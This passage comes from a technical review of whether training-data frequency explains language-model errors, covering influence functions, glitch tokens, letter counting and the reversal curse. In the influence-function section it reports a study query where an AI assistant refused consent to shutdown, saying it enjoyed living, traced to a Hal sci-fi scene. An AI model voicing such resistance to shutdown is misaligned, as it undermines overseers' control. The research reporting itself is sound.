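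In one of the corpora, the selection lowered cross-entropy from 11.32 to 10.93 bits, making the benchmarks' words about 31% more common. Average accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose from 59.1% to 61.9% in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and from 62.8% to 64.6% in one with 3.3 billion. Accuracy changed much less on four benchmarks that the researchers had not targeted. In the other corpus, removing documents that overlapped with the benchmarks reduced a gain of 4.1 percentage points to 3.4, so leaked test questions do not explain most of the benefit.

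This is good evidence that choosing training text similar to a benchmark improves scores, but it does not isolate the effect of word frequency, because documents that share a benchmark's words usually share its subjects and style too. The benefit is also probably close to the maximum, because the researchers knew in advance which benchmarks they would test the models on.

The scoring method also matters, because a score based on text probability is naturally sensitive to how well the training text matches the test. The software measured how probable each listed answer was as a continuation of the question and counted the most probable one as the model's choice, rather than having these models write answers.

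Word overlap did not rank the corpora correctly by score on an arithmetic benchmark or on tests of grammar and non-English languages. Kim and colleagues point out that their measure ignores word order and the facts that connect words. For tasks with a computable answer, then, the probability of the particular answer is a more useful predictor than the overall match between corpus and benchmark. Even where word overlap works, it predicts which corpus will produce a higher score, not which questions a model will get wrong.

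### Could the theory explain any result?

McCoy and colleagues call their approach teleological because it explains a system by the purpose that shaped it. They compare it to explanations in biology, such as the idea that birds that bury seeds need a good memory for places. Biologists have long objected that people can invent a purpose for almost any trait after seeing it, and McCoy and colleagues accept that such explanations can mislead.

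The o1 study argues that o1's improvement fits its theory because OpenAI trained the model to reason, and that the remaining frequency effects fit because the model was probably also trained to predict text. But the theory did not predict how strong each influence would be, so it could have explained other results too. If the effects had vanished, the study could have credited the training in reasoning, and if nothing had improved, it could have credited text prediction.

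GPT-4's failure on the keyboard cipher, which replaces each letter with the one to its right on a keyboard, is also hard to trace to one cause. The model scored 0%, which McCoy and colleagues attribute partly to its lack of experience with physical keyboards. But the task is also rare and its answers are improbable strings, so the theory allows at least three explanations. When the prompt listed the replacement for every letter, accuracy rose only to 12%, so missing knowledge of the keyboard was not the main obstacle.

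Some of the predictions could clearly have failed, however. A person who can decode rot-1 and rot-3 can presumably decode rot-2, but GPT-4 scored 82% on rot-1, 76% on rot-3 and 2% on rot-2. The theory also correctly predicted that models would write "own" instead of "owl", and that they would sort numbers about equally accurately in ascending and descending order.

Training-data frequency has also failed to predict some results. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift cipher in C4, yet GPT-4 did better on rot-1 and rot-3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained more textbook explanations than C4, where the smaller shifts are common, and fewer of the online forums that use rot-13. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Output probability also can't explain why GPT-4 decoded "This decision was influenced by" as "This decryption was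 engineered by". "Decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision", and probably came from the instructions, which were about ciphers.

Ku and colleagues argue that such departures from the Bayesian prediction are useful because they show which behaviour researchers must explain by studying the model's internal processes. This is a reasonable way to do research, but no result can count against the theory if researchers credit it with every success and explain every failure some other way.

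McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that models can't do them. This makes their claim more modest but harder to refute. A model that gets everything right would not contradict it, and they argue that any setting where the predicted difference appears supports it. They left the effects of post-training for later work and warned that other versions of the same model might behave differently. In informal tests, the chat version of GPT-4 was much better at reversing words than the version they studied.

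A stricter test would predict the size of the effect. Researchers could measure how often a model misreads a single enciphered letter, estimate how much more probable "own" is than "owl" in the sentence, and use the formula to calculate how often the model should write "own" instead of "owl". They could then compare this predicted rate with the model's error rate on sentences it has not seen.

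## Tracing behaviour to training documents with influence functions

Influence functions give each training document a score that estimates its effect on the probability of one output of a trained model, such as "Florence" as Dante's birthplace. Counting text requires researchers to decide in advance which text matters, and searches for names miss much of what a model learns from. Influence functions need no search term, so a document can score highly without containing "Dante" or "Florence".

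Retraining a model without a document would measure that document's effect directly, but a corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents, so doing this for each one is infeasible. An influence function estimates the effect from a single trained model.

### The formula

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. A document's influence on an output depends on three quantities:

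- The query gradient, **g**_query. The query is a prompt together with the answer under study. Its gradient is a list with one number per parameter, showing how fast the loss on that answer rises as the parameter increases.
- The document gradient, **g**_doc. This is the same kind of list for one training document.
- The Hessian, *H*. This square table describes the curvature of the average loss over the whole corpus, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the parameters move. High curvature means that the corpus holds a parameter firmly in place, because even a small move would raise the loss a lot.

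The score multiplies the query gradient by the inverse of the Hessian and by the document gradient:

influence = **g**_query · *H*⁻¹ **g**_doc

To see where this comes from, suppose that training has reached the lowest point of the average loss, where the slope is zero. Giving one document a little extra weight, ε, adds a slope of ε**g**_doc. The parameters then move until the curvature cancels that slope:

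*H* × (change in parameters) + ε**g**_doc = 0

The parameters therefore change by −ε*H*⁻¹**g**_doc, and multiplying this by the query gradient gives the change in the loss on the answer. Removing one of *n* documents is the same as setting ε to −1/*n*. The loss on the answer then rises by about 1/*n* times the influence score, so a positive score means the document supports the answer.

Suppose a model has two parameters. The query gradient is (2, 1), and the curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second.

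| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Document gradient | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Plain dot product with the query gradient | 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4 | 2 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Document gradient divided by curvature | (0.5, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Influence score | 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 1 | 2 × 0 + 1 × 4 = 4 |

The plain dot product ranks A first because A affects the parameter that matters most to the query. But the training loss curves eight times as sharply along that parameter as along the other, so removing A would hardly change it. Once the calculation includes this curvature, B has four times the influence of A.

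### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store or invert. Researchers use several approximations instead.

Gradient similarity takes the least compute of these methods. It ignores curvature and compares only the directions of the two gradients. In the example above, it would identify the wrong document.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, which estimates curvature from how gradients vary across the training text and the queries. It compresses each gradient from billions of numbers to 65,536. Even then, the compressed gradients for the 365 million passages of C4 took up 87 terabytes. TrackStar also gives less weight to whatever all the queries have in common, such as the wording of a question template, and scales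 every gradient to the same magnitude, because long passages would otherwise score highly for their length alone. Without scaling or the correction for shared wording, the method put a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 1.5% of facts. With scaling alone, the figure was 39.3%, and with both it was 51.5%.

After scaling, however, the score no longer estimates the size of an effect. In the two-parameter example, scaled scores that include curvature would be 0.58 for A and 0.82 for B. B still ranks first, but nobody could tell from these scores that its effect is four times as large as A's.

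EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) stays closer to the original formula. It treats each layer separately and approximates the layer's curvature using two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a table of a trillion entries with two tables of a million each. K-FAC is a simpler version without the eigenvalue correction.

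### What the score estimates in a neural network

The derivation assumes that training ends at a single point of lowest loss. But neural networks usually have many equally good solutions, and developers tend to stop training before reaching any of them. Bae, Ng and colleagues tested how much this matters in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). They trained five networks to recognise handwritten digits, deleted one training example at a time, retrained, and compared the actual change in loss with the influence function's estimate.

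| What they compared the estimates with | Correlation across the five networks |
|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | −0.55 to 0.45 |
| Further training from the finished parameters | −0.28 to 0.51 |
| A local adjustment of the finished network | 0.81 to 0.99 |

The local adjustment, called the proximal Bregman response function, starts from the finished network and reduces the weight of one example while penalising changes to the parameters or to the network's predictions on the training data. Influence functions therefore estimate how a finished model would respond to a small change in an example's weight, which can be very different from how the model would have turned out if it had been trained without that example. Even when the estimates were compared with the local adjustment, rank correlations were as low as 0.52 in one network, which matters when the scores are used to rank documents.

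Bae and colleagues argue that the mismatch with retraining is not always a fault. Part of it arises because retraining a half-trained network also trains it for longer, which has nothing to do with the deleted example. The local response is also enough for some jobs, such as finding mislabelled examples. This is a fair defence of the method as a debugging tool, but retraining is the relevant comparison for a frequency explanation, because that is a claim about what a model would have learned from a different corpus.

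The estimates also got worse as the researchers removed more examples at once. This is a serious limitation for questions about frequency, which concern many documents together. If 500 pages give Dante's birthplace, deleting any one of them may not affect the model's answer, even though deleting all 500 would.

Later work on language models supports this caution. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that influence functions in their original form perform poorly in practice. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting training data.

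### The first results for large language models

Before 2023, the largest models that researchers had studied with influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC to apply them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

In one query, a user asked an AI assistant whether it consented to being shut down, and the assistant refused, saying it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 highest-scoring passages shared short strings of words with this answer but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies, which had grown used to "existing under their own authority".

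For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Another passage described a man close to death in a desert. Both passages share a theme with the query, a wish to go on living or to avoid a parting, but they use few of the same words, so a search for "shut down" would probably have missed them.

Grosse and colleagues found the same shift towards more abstract connections in programming, mathematics and text in other languages. Influence was also spread over many passages, which suggests that models do not usually copy a handful of documents. Influence fell almost to zero when a passage mentioned the key phrases in the opposite order from the query.

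"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" concludes that the models' role-playing comes from imitating similar behaviour in the training text, not from sophisticated planning. The evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers checked their influence scores against the local adjustment that Bae and colleagues describe, rather than by removing the Hal scene and retraining. They could search only part of the corpus, and they calculated influence on the pretrained model, although the assistant had also gone through post-training.

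### Documents that show a method

Influence functions can also help to choose between the frequency counts that might explain an error. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to test whether models solve simple mathematical problems by retrieving answers from their training text. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they scored how much each of 5 million sampled training documents influenced its answers to 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions, such as "(7 − 4) × 7" or the slope of a line through two points.

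For factual questions, the 500 highest-scoring documents included one with the answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% of the time for the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Answers missing from the sample do not fully explain these low figures. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample included documents that contained the answer to one of the steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but did not score highly.

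The high-scoring documents for reasoning questions often showed how to solve that type of problem. Documents that explained how to calculate a slope, as a formula or in code, were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that supported the answer to one slope question also tended to support the answers to others with different numbers. For factual questions, the high-scoring documents mostly differed from one fact to the next.

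Similar wording could have produced this pattern, so Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. The pattern mostly disappeared, although some of the original pattern seemed to come from the way the models laid out their steps.

These results suggest that how often particular numbers or answers appear in a corpus is a poor guide to what a model needs for arithmetic. Task frequency is more promising if it counts documents that demonstrate the method and not just those that mention it. But Ruis and colleagues did not vary the number of such documents in pretraining. Their closest experiment used fine-tuning data, where removing high-scoring documents lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

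The other weakness is that the sample, at about 2.5 billion tokens, was a small part of the training text, so it could have missed rare documents that the models relied on for their answers. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple sums, because the answers that did appear in the sample had little influence.

### Finding the text that states a fact

Chang and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring documents for a factual answer are those that state the fact. They used 5,415 facts, a model with 8 billion parameters and all of C4, its training corpus. They compared how often TrackStar and the keyword search BM25 found a passage that stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each top passage from either method and measured the change in the probability of the right answer.

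| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability after one training step |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

TrackStar was better than keyword search at finding text that changes the model's prediction, but much worse at finding text that states the fact. In a smaller collection of Wikipedia sentences, the sentences TrackStar retrieved raised the fact's probability by 0.90%, while those labelled as stating the fact raised it by only 0.52%.

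However, the one-step test favours TrackStar, because a small training step on a document changes the loss on the answer by roughly the product of their gradients, which is close to what TrackStar calculates. The test also measures what a finished model can still learn from a passage. A page from which the model learned a fact early in training may have almost no effect by the end, because the model already predicts it well.

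The other passages TrackStar retrieved often contained only part of the fact. For example, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that for such rare facts, the model may guess a nationality from the name. In all, 62% of the top passages mentioned at least part of the answer, and these mentions could make the model more likely to give that answer to any question.

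They also traced 1,592 wrong answers. In 28.5% of cases, at least one of the top ten passages supported the "wrong" answer, often because it was also correct. For instance, the test listed Ricky Gervais as a comedian and the model answered "actor". Partial matches were much more common. When the model gave English instead of French as the language of "Présent", one of the top passages repeatedly stated that an entry was "only available in English". One would expect this if a strong answer prior caused the error.

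TrackStar's selections moved closer to the passages that state the fact as models grew and trained for longer. But its advantage over keyword search may not carry over to other settings. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar one-step test in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, using a small model they had trained on Wikipedia abstracts. Training on TrackStar's top ten passages changed the probability of a generated sentence by 8.9%, compared with 8.8% for ten random passages and 57.0% for BM25's top ten. They tested only 25 sentences and left out TrackStar's correction for wording that queries share, but BM25's lead was large.

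### Why common facts are hard to trace

Influence scores can become less reliable as a fact becomes more common, which is their most worrying weakness for a frequency explanation. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function. The model could have learned these facts only from documents the researchers wrote, so they knew exactly which documents a good method should find.

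EK-FAC ranked the correct document first about 70% of the time when each fact had a single document. When each fact had 50 documents, only 45% of the 50 highest-scoring documents were correct. With the same change, TRAK, a forerunner of TrackStar, fell from about 90% to below 10%. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the format of the test questions lowered TRAK's score almost to zero and also reduced EK-FAC's. Keyword search did well throughout, partly because each invented function had a unique name.

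Yu and colleagues identified two reasons for these failures. First, the evidence for a fact usually lies in a few tokens, and averaging over a whole document dilutes it. Second, the usual loss produces small gradients for those tokens once the model has learned them. If the model gives a token probability *p*, the token's gradient contains a factor of 1 − *p*. At a probability of 99%, this factor is only 0.01, so a document can get a low score because the model has learned its contents well.

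Replacing the loss with one that lacks this factor, and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. Changing the loss also helped on a separate set of real facts, where Yu and colleagues checked the results by retraining. But most published findings, including those of Grosse, Ruis and Chang, predate this correction. In those studies, a low score for a document that states a common fact is weak evidence that the document did not influence the model.

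### A controlled test

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions find relevant documents in pretraining data. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For each test item that only the full model got right, they used influence functions to score the training sentences and checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences were among those removed for the second model.

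The models used the GPT-2 architecture and trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text from Common Corpus, or on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The researchers compared gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC. To isolate each pattern or fact, they scored each training sentence against a right sentence, such as "Paris is in France", and a wrong one, such as "Paris is in Germany", then ranked the training sentences by the difference between the two scores. The table gives the best result of the three methods.

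| What the researchers separated | Example | Share of the top ten that contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Restrictions on questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% |
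| Facts, Common Corpus | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | The same kind of fact | 26% |

Even the lowest of these figures is far better than chance. The researchers scored about 5 million sentences for each fact. If 50 of them named both Warsaw and Poland, a random sample of ten would include one of the 50 about once in 10,000 tries. But readers should still expect most of the top ten sentences for a fact not to link the two names.

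K-FAC was best for all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar was best for facts, while gradient similarity was always the weakest. Keyword search found reflexive pronouns perfectly, because a search for "himself" is enough. It did worse than the best influence method on facts, which seems to contradict Chang and colleagues, probably because the ranking compared right and wrong sentences. These differ only in the answer, so the keyword scores mostly reflect whether a training text names France or Germany. Keyword search improved substantially when the researchers ranked by the right sentence alone.

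Sindlinger and colleagues also found that, for facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top-ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% had no main verb, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to scaling gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence. Between 4% and 9% expressed the right relation but with a different answer, for example by naming the capital of Germany.

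The large share of sentences with only one name could reflect an error in the scores or the way models actually learn. Retraining experiments by Nadkarni and colleagues and by Oji and colleagues give some support to the second explanation, because text that named only the subject or the answer helped their models learn the link. But these experiments don't show that the particular sentences selected with K-FAC helped. Testing that would require removing those sentences and retraining.

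In the step that verified what the models had learned, removing the sentences with a grammatical pattern often lowered accuracy to chance. With words that need a negative, for example, accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, where guessing would score 50%. The drop for facts was surprisingly small. The researchers removed every sentence that named both the subject and the answer, plus sentences that named just one of them if that name was fairly rare. Accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points on Common Corpus, from 18.8% to 15.1%, and by 3.2 points on Wikipedia, from 20.5% to 17.3%.

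These small drops are the net result of larger losses and gains. The Wikipedia test covered 3,221 facts, so the full model got about 660 right and the filtered model about 557. But the filtered model got 261 of the full model's correct answers wrong, or about 40%, so it must have gotten about 158 facts right that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute gains to the loss of competing answers. For example, a model trained on less text about Warsaw may stop choosing it as the capital of the Czech Republic and correctly choose Prague.

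Some of the changes may also be random. The researchers trained each model only once and gave the two models their text in different orders, so the models would have disagreed on some facts even if their data had been the same. If some of the 261 facts changed by chance, the removed sentences were not the reason the full model knew them, and even a perfect method need not have ranked those sentences highly. The figures of 26% and 35% could therefore somewhat understate how well influence functions trace facts.

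### Indirect evidence for grammar

If most high-scoring sentences lack the property under study, the natural test is to remove them as a group. Dai, Zhou and colleagues did this for 15 grammatical patterns in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026). They trained five 67-million-parameter models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and scored every sentence with EK-FAC. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it, took the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained without them.

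As a control, the researchers removed 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and with similarly common words. Removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 patterns in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the high-scoring sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 sentences chosen by keyword search. The researchers measured accuracy on test sentences they had not used to calculate the scores.

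The effect was specific to each pattern. Removing a pattern's own high-scoring sentences lowered performance on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing another pattern's, so the method was not just picking generally useful sentences. Many high-scoring sentences had part of the relevant structure. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" scored highly for a pattern in which a reflexive pronoun must agree with a subject that contains a relative clause. The sentence has a reflexive pronoun that agrees with its subject, but no relative clause.

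When Dai and colleagues put the sentences that contained each pattern back into the ranking, these sentences made up at most 34.1% of the top 60,000. This shows that counting only sentences with the exact pattern would miss text that affects whether a model learns it. The low share does not mean that sentences with the pattern are unimportant, because for ten of the 15 patterns the whole corpus had too few of them to fill the list.

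Accuracy generally fell most on patterns the models had barely learned. On one, the original models scored 31%, worse than guessing. In such cases, removing text may have changed how the models responded to the test's sentence templates more than it changed their knowledge of grammar. Dai and colleagues caution that their experiment does not show that the scores predict how much accuracy will fall.

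### What a high score supports

Suppose a model gives Rome as Dante's birthplace, and the highest-scoring document for this answer is a page listing hotels in Rome. The score is evidence only that giving this page slightly more weight in training would probably make the finished model a little more likely to answer "Rome". The model did not necessarily learn the answer from that page, and deleting the page might change nothing if thousands of similar ones remain.

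The page is still a useful lead because it suggests a type of text that a search for "Dante" would not have found. To show that such text causes the error, researchers would have to retrain the model with many hotel pages removed and compare it with a model retrained after a random deletion, as Dai and colleagues did for grammar. Researchers also need this check when they use influence scores to look for the examples behind emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of flawed examples.

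Even that experiment would show only that the hotel pages matter as a group. A frequency explanation also has to predict how often the model will make the error when the corpus contains half or twice as many hotel pages. To test this, researchers have to vary the number of those pages across several training runs.

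## Errors from tokenization, fact direction and problem size

Retraining a large model several times to test one explanation is too expensive for most researchers. They can instead compare how well training-data frequency and a rival explanation predict the same errors. Frequency explains one of two similar-looking problems with tokens very well and the other hardly at all.

### Tokens missing from the training text

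A tokenizer splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-4o receives "strawberry" as three numbers, one each for "st", "raw" and "berry", rather than as ten letters, so it has to learn spellings from other text.

Before training the model, developers build this vocabulary by repeatedly merging neighbouring pieces of text, often from a smaller or different collection. A string that is common in that collection can get its own token but hardly ever appear in the model's training text. The best-known example is the username "SolidGoldMagikarp". People call these glitch tokens because they can make a model produce garbled or irrelevant text.

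A low count in the training data directly affects how well a model learns a token. The model stores a list of numbers for each token it can read, and in most models the training text changes that list only when the token appears. Other text therefore can't train a missing token, although a model can often learn a rare fact from related text.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes a way to detect glitch tokens without searching a corpus. Many training methods shrink unused parameters towards zero, so the numbers that represent a rarely trained token tend to be unusually small. Land and Bartolo ranked tokens by signs like this one, then prompted the model to repeat each likely candidate. They confirmed a candidate as a glitch token if the model's probability of producing it stayed below 1%.

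For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo v1.7, the signs of undertraining agreed closely with real token counts from the training data across ten orders of magnitude. In a repetition test of all 49,575 tokens, the model failed on 191. Of these, 175 were among the 993 tokens with the strongest signs of undertraining, so the failure rate was 18% in that group and 0.03% in the rest. Undertraining therefore makes failure far more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

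Models that share a tokenizer can have very different numbers of glitch tokens. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text. Land and Bartolo confirmed 200 glitch tokens in GPT-J, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", and 67 in the largest GPT-2. OLMo uses GPT-NeoX's tokenizer and had more than 170, while GPT-NeoX, whose developers built the tokenizer from the model's own training corpus, had 10. A mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model can explain these gaps, which the shared vocabulary can't, although the models also differ in other ways.

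The explanation also correctly predicted failures in closed models. Land and Bartolo tested OpenAI models on tokens that open models with the same tokenizer had mishandled. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o failed on many of them.

Glitch tokens made up only about 0.1 to 1% of a typical vocabulary, and few people type strings such as "useRalative". Frequency explains glitch-token errors very well, but they are a small part of the errors in ordinary use.

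### Miscounted letters

In 2024, many leading models could not count the letter "r" in "strawberry". In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) tested whether such errors are another result of too little training text about particular words or tokens. They asked eight models of the time to count every letter in 10,000 words, without writing out any reasoning, and marked a word as wrong if any count was wrong. GPT-4o did best, with errors in 17% of words. Most of the others made errors in more than half.

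If rarity caused the errors, they should become less common as frequency rises, giving a clearly negative correlation.

| Predictor | Rank correlation with errors, across the eight models |
|---|---|
| Frequency of the word | −0.05 to 0.02 |
| Average frequency of its tokens | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Number of tokens | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Number of letters | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| Number of letters minus number of different letters | 0.45 to 0.72 |

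The last predictor measures repetition as the number of letters in a word minus the number of different letters. "Strawberry" has ten letters but only eight different ones, so it scores 2. Part of this predictor's correlation with errors comes from word length, because a longer word gives a model more chances to make a mistake. But Fu and colleagues also looked at letters individually, and in every model the error rate rose sharply for letters that appeared more than once.

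Two features of the test could hide a frequency effect. The word counts came from a public list based on a trillion words, not from the models' training data. The researchers also drew their 10,000 test words at random from the third of a million on the list, so only about 300 would be among the 10,000 most common. The test therefore mostly compares rare words with very rare ones. Even so, repetition predicted errors well in the same sample, while word frequency predicted almost nothing.

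Fu and colleagues argue that tokenization, the usual rival explanation, is not the main reason models miscount letters, because the models seldom reported letters that were absent from a word. The models also did about equally badly whether two copies of a letter fell in the same token or in different ones, which makes it unlikely that splitting words causes the errors. Tokenization could still contribute, since a model could have learned that "berry" contains an "r" without learning that it contains two.

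The frequency of answers, rather than of words, might explain some of the errors. Most letters appear in a given word once or not at all, and Fu and colleagues suggest that models may favor answers of zero or one. Such an answer prior could explain why the errors on letters that appear two or three times were mostly too low, but not why the errors on letters that appear once were mostly too high in seven of the eight models. There were far fewer errors on letters that appear once, however.

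In this version, the uncommon answers are also the ones that require counting, so an answer prior and the difficulty of counting predict nearly the same errors. With longer lists, McCoy and colleagues could separate the two by comparing common numbers with their neighbours, but "one" and "two" don't allow this comparison.

### Facts learned in one direction

A co-occurrence count ignores the order of the names. A sentence adds one to the count whether it names Dante before Florence or Florence before Dante. The count therefore can't predict that a model will be able to use a fact in one direction but not the other.

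Berglund, Tong and colleagues showed that this happens in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Each fact appeared in 30 differently worded sentences, always with the name and description in the same order. They then asked the model questions in both directions.

| Order in the training sentences | Accuracy when asked for the name | Accuracy when asked for the description |
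|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 0.0% | 50.0% |

The name and description occurred together equally often in every cell of this table, so any prediction based on co-occurrence counts must give the same accuracy for both directions. For the first row, the best single prediction is 48.4%, which is wrong by about 48 percentage points in each direction. After name-first training, models given the description assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Adding more facts and varying the training settings did not help. Models can reverse a fact when it appears in the prompt, so GPT-3 could not have lacked the ability altogether.

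An order-sensitive count does much better. The training data contained 30 sentences in one order and none in the other, so this count correctly predicts that the model will succeed in the first direction and fail in the second. Grosse and colleagues found that influence scores also depended on order, falling almost to zero when a passage had the key phrases in the opposite order.

The evidence from real facts is harder to interpret. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it was right for only 33% of the pairs, even with ten attempts. They suspect that the pretraining data put the parent first less often, but they couldn't count how often because they had no access to the data. The number of times each name appears would also predict the failure, because far more text mentions Tom Cruise than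 his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. The comparison also exaggerates the gap, since it reversed only the pairs for which GPT-4 had correctly named the parent.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that even a very large corpus won't contain every fact in both orders, because most facts are rare (Zipf's law). If one mention in five uses the less common order, a fact with 30 mentions will almost certainly appear in both orders, but a fact with three has a 51% chance (0.8³) of appearing only in the usual one. When the researchers trained models on the same text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, the models did far better on reversed questions. The backward copies added the missing order but no new facts, so this is good causal evidence for counting a fact's mentions separately for each order.

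Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, ruled out the related explanation that models don't learn what the relations mean. They trained small models from scratch on text about invented families. For some people, the text said only that A was the father of B, never that B was the son of A. At their best, the models could still name A's son more than 95% of the time, a question that, like the training text, puts A before B. Accuracy dropped substantially when B came first and the models had to name A. Counting how often the names appear in each order predicts this difference, but counting the exact statement "B is the son of A" would have predicted failure on both questions.

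No count of the training text, even an order-sensitive one, can fully predict failures for every kind of model, because the training method alone can make a large difference. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which was trained to fill in gaps using the text on both sides, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. Changing how Llama was trained on the facts raised its score by about 70 percentage points.

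A better measure might be how often training required the model to produce A from text that included B. For a model that only predicts the next token, this is the same as counting how often B appears before A. For a model that fills gaps, it depends on which words the training hides. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), models that combined next-token prediction with gap-filling could reverse a fact, but their accuracy fell to zero if training never hid the first item. Even these models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. In models that learned only by filling gaps, hiding the first item was not enough, so this count is incomplete too. It is also harder to use because it requires knowing how the developer trained the model as well as which text they used.

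The reversal curse is weaker in current models but has not disappeared. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and found that they still did worse on reversed questions. The disadvantage vanished when the questions were multiple-choice, and reasoning before answering helped especially on reversed questions. The researchers see the disadvantage as another failure of recall.

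Success on multiple-choice questions or with reasoning doesn't show that the model had learned the reversed link. Given "Oasis" as an option, a model can check whether "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" sounds right, which uses the fact in its original direction. Reasoning could produce candidates to check in the same way.

### Early failure at River Crossing

Researchers disagreed in 2025 about whether scarce examples could explain failures on puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a boat that holds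 *k* people. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. With ten disks, its first mistake often came around move 100. But it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, breaking a rule after only about four. The researchers thought this likely meant that River Crossing puzzles with more than two pairs "are scarce on the web", so models may rarely have seen them in training or memorised them.

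This is a claim about task frequency, but Shojaee and colleagues did not count any examples. They inferred from the failure that examples were scarce, so the failure can't also test that claim. It also isn't obvious that examples are scarce, because they describe their puzzle as a generalization of the classic missionaries and cannibals problem, which normally has three of each and a boat for two.

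The model did worse on River Crossing even though it takes fewer moves, so the individual moves must have been harder for it. If the model had got each move right 99% of the time in both puzzles, it would have completed River Crossing's 11 moves 90% of the time and the other puzzle's 31 moves 73% of the time (0.99³¹).

#### Impossible puzzles and output limits

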